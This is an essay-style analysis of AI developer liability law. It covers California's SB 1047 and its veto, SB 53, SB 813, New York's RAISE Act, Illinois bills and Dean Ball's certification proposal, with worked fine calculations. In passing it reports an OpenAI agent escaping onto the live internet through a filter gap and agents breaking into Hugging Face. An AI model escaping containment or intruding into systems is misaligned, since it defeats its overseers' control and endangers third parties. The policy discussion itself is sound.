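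The new part was how the state could enforce that duty. Under existing law, a careless developer owes nothing until someone is hurt. Under SB 1047, the carelessness could itself be a violation, and the attorney general could go to court about it without finding a victim. The bill also listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety plan;
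- whether it had followed the plan;
- how the plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

The bill's savings clause preserved existing rights and remedies, so private lawsuits would have continued under the old rules. The bill would probably have helped plaintiffs, who could have used the published plan, the audit and any breach of the bill's rules as evidence of the developer's negligence. The February version came closer to addressing these suits directly. It would have required a new state agency to draft model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a model's dangerous abilities, with a list of factors much like the one above.

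Mowshowitz thought the bill changed little about what would happen after a disaster. He argued that a developer that failed to take reasonable care and caused a critical harm would already face a lawsuit, would probably lose, and might owe massive punitive damages. His view is more confident than the scarce case law allows, since a developer might still blame the criminal who misused its model. The bill's phrase "materially enabled" weakened that defence in suits by the attorney general, but the defence might still have succeeded against private victims.

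### The February and August versions

The final version kept the outline of the original but differed from it on the four points that developers had argued about most.

| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Reasonably exclude the possibility that the model has a hazardous capability, or follow a plan that gives "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Take reasonable care |
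| Pre-harm enforcement | Fines for any violation, but injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions without that condition |
| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division, whose guidance developers of possibly dangerous models had to follow | No new division; an existing agency issues optional guidance and binding rules for auditors, and a nine-member board approves its regulations |
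| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost excluding labour, and 30 per cent for later violations; perjury for false certification; possible deletion of the model | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power, and 30 per cent for later violations; no perjury; no mention of deletion |

The February standard was by far the hardest to meet. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make what the bill called a positive safety determination. This required ruling out that the model would have a *hazardous capability*, or come close to having one, even after other people modified it. A developer that couldn't rule this out could still train the model, but only under a list of restrictions, and not if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

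Under the February version of the bill, an official who found a violation could seek a fine immediately but could not normally get an injunction until someone was hurt or in imminent danger. By August the bill had reversed this, so an official could seek an injunction immediately but had to wait to seek a fine.

### A poor safety plan that has hurt no one

Suppose a developer has spent $500 million on a model, not counting salaries, and that $400 million of this was for computing power. Its safety plan is poor. It skips obvious tests and doesn't explain when the company would shut the model down. The model has been on sale for a year, has hurt no one and poses no imminent threat. (The figures are invented.)

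The February version required the attorney general to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules. The court could fine the company up to $50 million, and up to $150 million for a later violation. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could be prosecuted for perjury. The court could not issue an injunction or order the model deleted, because there was no harm or imminent threat. But a separate paragraph listed a full shutdown order without requiring harm or an imminent threat, so the attorney general could at least have asked for one.

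Under the August version, the same company would owe no fine, but the attorney general could ask a judge to order it to improve the plan or withdraw the model. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a demanding test when nothing has gone wrong. The company would also face more public pressure, because it would have had to publish its plan and its auditor's report. Under the February version, it would have sent the plan only to the Frontier Model Division.

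Suppose that a good plan would cost $10 million. If the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attorney general will sue and win the maximum fine, its expected fine under the February version is $15 million, so it pays for the good plan. Under the August version, the maximum fine is $40 million and depends on harm occurring. If the poor plan carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident that the state can trace to it, the expected fine is only $2 million. Damages would have to average more than $160 million per accident to make the good plan worthwhile.

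That is plausible for the harms the bill covered, but it depends on the company believing the 5 per cent figure. Under the February version, a company that thought its model was harmless would still have had to worry about the fine.

### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic (2024) set out its objections in a letter on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. It said it would support the bill only if legislators made all the changes it listed. By then, the Legislature had softened some of the February rules by adding the $100 million threshold and requiring developers only to consider official guidance. But the attorney general could still seek fines from a developer even if it had hurt no one.

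In its letter, Anthropic agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that the law should provide them, but it objected to officials deciding in advance what counted as good safety practice. The company's leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that the state could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe because the field was so new, and that companies needed freedom to experiment. It added that a new agency with no experience building frontier models would make mistakes more likely.

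Anthropic proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Each large developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe or enforce what was in it. Before any harm occurred, officials could act only if a developer failed to produce, publish or follow a plan, if it lied about the plan, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

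Anthropic explained the shared liability by contrasting a model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer isn't responsible, because it had no realistic way to prevent this. A developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers should have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Anthropic saw this as strengthening and clarifying existing tort law.

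Anthropic applied the liability-first argument to a bill that legislators were about to vote on. Like Weil, it argued that developers know more than officials about which precautions work, and that liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. It also thought deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", which is similar to another of Weil's arguments.

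But Anthropic left out the parts of Weil's plan that deal with the largest harms. It proposed negligence instead of strict liability and asked for neither compulsory insurance nor extra damages after a near miss. Its shared liability applied only to catastrophes with mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The proposal therefore did nothing about the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. A sceptic who ignores a real risk also endangers everyone else.

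Another problem with comparing each plan with best practice is that a weak plan meets the standard if every company's plan is weak. Courts can sometimes find a whole industry careless, as one did with the tugboats that had no radios, but Anthropic's proposal contained no instruction to do so.

Some in the safety community disliked the proposal. In a LessWrong discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, one commenter called it "particularly concerning" that Anthropic had asked legislators to hold companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" instead of deciding how to prevent them.

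### What Anthropic got

Wiener announced a set of amendments on 15 August. They gave Anthropic much of what it wanted.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its duties to an existing agency |
| Much narrower enforcement before harm | Ended fines without harm or an imminent threat, but kept injunctions |
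| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Added it |
| Remove perjury | Removed it |
| Drop rules that made developers and computing providers publish uniform prices | Dropped them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Drop the requirement for computing providers to check their largest customers | Kept it |
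| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | Kept it |

In one respect, legislators limited fines more than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic would have let officials act against a developer that failed to publish a safety plan before any harm occurred. Under the final bill, such a developer could be fined only if the failure led to harm or an imminent threat, though a judge could order it to write a plan.

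On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Amodei particularly approved of tying a developer's liability to the quality of its safety plan. He still worried that the attorney general could seek an injunction under any part of the bill before harm had occurred, which he called a possible "vector for overreach".

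That power was one of the few provisions in the final bill that could restrain a developer that was unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe or was confident that none would happen. Calvin's account of California law suggests that judges would have used it sparingly.

Liability was partly a stopgap for Anthropic. Amodei did not expect to rely on deterrence permanently, and he thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had established what worked. He also named private regulators and insurance rules as other ways to give developers an incentive. By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a federal bill that would let officials ask a judge to block a dangerous model before release.

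### How the bill's supporters judged the change

Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, said that limiting the fines answered worries about premature enforcement and that the bill still protected the public. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, an appeal for support on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the amendment as "narrowing, but not eliminating, pre-harm enforcement".

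Mowshowitz was less comfortable with the amendments. He thought several of them, such as the end of the pricing rules, improved the bill, but he considered the change to fines a big compromise. He found it "rather scary" to wait until after a large harm to impose serious fines when that harm might be catastrophic. He still supported the bill because he thought it was the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get. He valued it mainly for making developers publish their safety plans and test results, because outsiders could then criticise a bad plan and, in an extreme case, the attorney general could ask a court to intervene. He also warned opponents that if a disaster happened first, legislators would pass something much harsher.

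The rule on fines was a little stronger than Mowshowitz's description suggests. The attorney general could seek a fine if a violation caused any injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if it caused no critical harm. If the developer with the $400 million computing bill broke the rules and an AI agent stole $10,000 as a result, the fine could be up to $40 million.

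This resembles the penalties for near misses that Hanson and Weil want. It also covers some accidents that their plans don't cover, such as the OpenAI agent's escape onto the live internet in September 2026. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a fine for the escape if a violation had created an imminent threat, though the threat might have been hard to prove.

However, the fine was small by their standards, and it depended on the model's training cost rather than on how close the model had come to causing a catastrophe. The maximum fine would be lower for a cheap model that nearly started a pandemic than for an expensive one that stole the money in someone's bank account.

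Industry opponents thought even this version held the wrong people liable. A coalition letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024) objected that developers would be liable for harm from models that others had built on theirs, and said this would stop them from releasing large models openly. The objection has some merit for models that anyone can modify, but the final bill held a developer responsible only if it had broken the rules.

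OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### Passage and veto

The state Senate had approved an earlier version 32 to 1, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) recorded in June. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the bill. While Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, Ramakrishnan published his newspaper article in favour of building on tort law.

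Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons in his message to the Senate. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of how people used the model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

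None of these stated reasons concerned liability. Newsom did not mention damages, negligence, lawsuits or the attorney general's powers. He did say that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but that is hardly an argument against making developers liable. He may have been thinking of the industry's fear of lawsuits when he warned against curtailing innovation, but he tied that warning to the bill's focus on large models.

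Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not afford "to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". That puts him closer to the February version's approach than to Anthropic's, at least in principle.

Newsom's first two objections concern problems with ex ante rules. A legislature that wants developers to write plans and hire auditors must specify in advance which developers the rules cover, and computing power is a crude way to choose them. Ordinary tort law needs no such threshold. If a small, cheap model helps someone poison a water supply, the victims can sue its developer, and the court will look at how people used the model. A supporter of liability over regulation could have quoted much of the veto message, but Newsom did not answer in it the usual objections to relying on liability for the worst disasters.

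In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Wiener said in his own statement that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, and that voluntary promises were not enforceable. He was right that no American law required a frontier developer to have a safety plan. But developers still owed an ordinary duty of care, and injured people could still sue under it. California therefore relied on liability without the new safety rules until Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later.

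## Liability after the veto: SB 53 and protection from suits in return for certification

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener based the new bill on the recommendations of a report on frontier AI policy, which experts convened by Newsom had published after the veto. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and leaves liability for a catastrophe to existing law.

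### What SB 53 requires and penalises

Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them, and then follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model;
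- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- let staff who work on safety report dangers without retaliation.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

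Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about the risks from its models, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care or its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages or an order to withdraw a dangerous model. A savings clause preserves existing rights and remedies, so injured people can still sue for negligence.

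SB 53 comes close to the limited enforcement before harm that Anthropic asked for in July 2024, but it omits what Anthropic proposed in exchange, which was that developers with inadequate plans would share liability after a catastrophe.

The invented developer in the earlier example spent $400 million on computing power and published a poor safety plan. Under SB 53, it would owe nothing for the plan's quality as long as the plan covered the required topics and the company followed it. If the company broke the plan and had a 30 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine, its expected fine would be $300,000. Under the first version of SB 1047, the expected fine for the poor plan was $15 million, enough to justify spending $10 million on a good one.

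SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. But it penalises companies for breaking promises they write themselves, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

### Why supporters accepted a law without new liability

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the lack of new liability as a point in SB 53's favour. Its press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, describes SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law and states that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

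SB 53's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, Encode AI (2025) praised its "trust-but-verify" approach. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, urged Newsom to approve the bill, arguing that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Supporters who had seen Newsom veto the stronger SB 1047 preferred a modest law to another veto.

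They also had reason to think the law would help with liability indirectly. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies could show judges and juries what counts as reasonable care in the industry. If four developers test whether their models can escape containment and a fifth doesn't, a victim of the fifth company's model can prove that difference from public documents. The policies help victims less if all five are weak.

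Legislators then removed much of the verification that Encode had praised. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so developers have to report fewer near misses. The law would probably not have required OpenAI to report its agent's escape onto the live internet in September 2026, because nobody was hurt and the agent got out through a gap in a filter, apparently without deceiving anyone.

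Anthropic supported SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups wanted further changes. Transformer reported that their complaints had shifted from lawsuits to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state rules. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, said some industry critics were "just never going to be happy".

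Other critics thought Wiener had given up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Transformer doubted that it was strong enough to protect against the extinction risks that worry safety researchers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version the following March. The act treats liability almost the same way California's law does. The state attorney general enforces the act, and injured people get no private right of action, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains.

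New York's legislature first approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The higher maximum for repeat violations is the main difference from SB 53. Even $3 million is less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered, and neither state's penalties compensate victims.

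### Ball's proposal for private certification

California and New York added safety rules and left liability roughly where it was. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised the White House on AI, wanted to let developers earn protection from liability by accepting stricter oversight. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the scheme in seven steps:

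1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private organisations to set safety standards. They must have technical expertise and be independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to be certified by one of them, which audits it every year.
3. A certified developer is immune from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each certifier and decides whether to renew its licence.
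5. A developer loses its immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A certifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier.

Ball accepts that tort law should cover many harms from AI. If a model escaped during a company's own testing and defrauded people, the company would still be liable. The immunity would therefore not have protected OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it would protect the developer in the opening example, whose model a criminal uses to write a computer worm.

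Ball's main argument for treating misuse differently is that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Liability for negligence depends on which harms a company could have foreseen, and Ball thinks almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of AI. He imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and argues that nobody would sell the water if the owner had to pay for everything the drinkers did afterwards.

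The comparison leaves out Anthropic's point that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker or an electricity company, can train its product to refuse dangerous requests. Negligence law would also make the developer pay only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, not for everything its customers did. Ball himself notes that governments heavily regulate many of these protected industries. A phone company can't opt out of that regulation, whereas an AI developer could decline certification.

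Ball's practical objections are stronger. Victims have a reason to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. In his example, a Chinese start-up sells a poorly safeguarded agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and an American victim would find Anthropic by far the easiest company to sue. Juries have also awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball fears a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

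### Who would volunteer, and which certifier they would choose

Voluntary certification misses companies that liability also fails to deter, because immunity is worth only what a developer would otherwise expect to pay in damages. In the opening example, suppose a certifier insists on the $300 million of safety work. A developer that could pay for all the damage would accept, because under negligence law it would otherwise expect to pay $1 billion. A developer with only $10 billion has too little to lose to justify the work, so it would stay out of the scheme and release the model anyway. A rich developer that wrongly thought its model was harmless would also stay out.

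Ball wants several certifiers to compete so that they find cheaper and better methods of inspection, but they might also compete by being lenient. To discourage this, he proposes that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer that certifier has certified loses its immunity, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

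Whether this works depends on how willing the commission is to act. Suppose immunity saves a developer $100 million a year, and a strict certifier's demands cost $40 million a year more than a lenient one's. The developer will choose the lenient certifier unless that raises its chance of losing a year's immunity by at least 40 percentage points. Officials might hesitate to expose a whole group of companies to lawsuits over an accident that one of them caused.

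Ball also offers weaker versions. The immunity could end above a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, such as $500 million. Or certification could create a *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney tried to enact a similar scheme in SB 813. The bill was sponsored by Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself and where Ball was a fellow. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence to a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional.

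This went well beyond Ball's proposal. It covered accidents as well as misuse, and it protected reckless and grossly negligent companies. It also protected businesses that only used a certified system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the committee's staff, gives the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

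Consumer lawyers, child-safety advocates and business groups all opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred existing international standards bodies. Both thought the scheme gave industry too small a role. Twenty-one individuals supported the bill, including academics who argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency.

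McNerney agreed in April to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. This was a large concession because a victim suing for negligence already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, and under the amendment that evidence could overcome the presumption. Certification would so probably have added little to the protection developers already had. The bill stalled in committee in May.

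The Senate passed a revised version in January 2026, and Newsom signed the final one on 9 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no protection from suits. It requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for recognising *independent verification organisations*, the kind of private auditors that Weil criticised. Developers don't have to hire one, but if a developer does and someone later sues, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

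That is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards. It also has nearly the same effect as Weil's savings clause. But developers can still choose and pay their auditors, which Weil objected to, although the payment can't depend on the result.

### The arguments over a conditional shield

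The main objection to immunity is that it turns a minimum standard into a maximum. Suppose the certifier in the opening example requires only a $50 million programme, which cuts the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. An immune developer has no financial reason to do more, leaving third parties with $800 million of expected harm. Without immunity, a developer that could pay for the damage would carry out the full $300 million programme if it expected a court to require it, and the expected harm would fall to $200 million.

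The Judiciary Committee's staff made the same point about SB 813, warning of a "check-the-box" approach in which certified developers stop looking for new dangers. They added that businesses using a certified system would have a reason not to examine it, because ignorance would help them show that any harm was unintentional. Ramakrishnan later made a similar argument about ordinary liability. A shield that excludes only intentional misconduct would make the problem worse, because a company could lose its protection by knowing about a danger but not by carelessly failing to find it.

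A shield could also lock in immature methods. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, warned lawmakers against creating expectations too early about what the rules should be. If certifiers required a test that later research showed to be useless, a certified developer could keep using it without fear of a lawsuit. Ball answers that competing certifiers would revise their standards faster than a regulator would, but they would do so only if developers didn't prefer the old, cheaper standards.

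Supporters of certification reply that courts set standards badly. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, Fathom doubts that judges and juries have the necessary expertise, and it adds that verdicts come too late to guide developers. A juror might have to assess which safety tests a company should have chosen ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed. This is a good reason to have experts write standards, but it doesn't show that compliance should end a case. Under the final SB 813, a jury can hear what the experts recommended and still decide that the company should have done more.

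Certification would also bring outsiders into a company before anything went wrong, which damages can't do. California's decision to drop audits from SB 53 made it easier to argue that developers would accept inspection only in exchange for immunity, but Illinois then required audits without offering immunity. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Latham & Watkins (2026) explain that, as in California and New York, only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

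The Illinois audits are weaker than the ones Ball has in mind. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditors check whether a company has complied with its own standards, whereas Ball's certifiers would write the standards. Developers might demand more in return for accepting outside standards, so the Illinois audits show only that some inspection is possible without protection from suits.

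### Illinois's bill to limit liability for mass harm

While Illinois legislators were considering audits, they also had before them SB 3444, a bill filed by Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026 that would have protected developers from suits over the largest disasters. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage, including those involving biological and nuclear weapons. A developer would not have been liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

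The bill required much less than Ball's scheme in exchange for protection, and developers didn't need an outside certifier. According to the synopsis in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. In 2025, Lehane had asked Newsom to treat much the same commitments as compliance with safety rules, but not as grounds for immunity.

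| | How a developer qualifies | What it is protected from | When it loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | A licensed private body certifies it | All tort claims over misuse by others | It is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A designated private body certifies its system | All claims for injury or property damage | Its misconduct is intentional |
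| SB 813, after the April 2025 amendments | The same | The court presumes that it took due care | Evidence shows otherwise |
| Illinois SB 3444 | It publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report | Claims over mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage | It causes the harm intentionally or recklessly |

Under SB 3444, a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage could have owed all of it but, oddly, would have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1.1 billion, which was above the bill's threshold for immunity. One of Ball's weaker versions would instead give immunity for smaller harms and impose full or partial liability for larger ones. The Future of Life Institute's model law, published in July, uses almost the same thresholds as SB 3444 but makes developers strictly liable above them.

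A defender of the bill could point out that immunity changes little for a disaster like a pandemic, since no developer could pay for one anyway. Immunity could matter more for a $2 billion cyberattack, because the richest developers could afford the damages and the threat of having to pay them might help to prevent the attack.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said transparency laws should make companies accountable and not offer "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This stance was consistent with Anthropic's position on SB 1047.

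Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, said there was "no reason existing AI companies should be facing reduced liability" (quoted in Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). He cited the group's own poll, in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the poll question was broader than the bill, SB 3444, which would have required developers to publish safety documents and kept them liable for smaller harms. Wisor thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Its committee deadline was extended three times, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.
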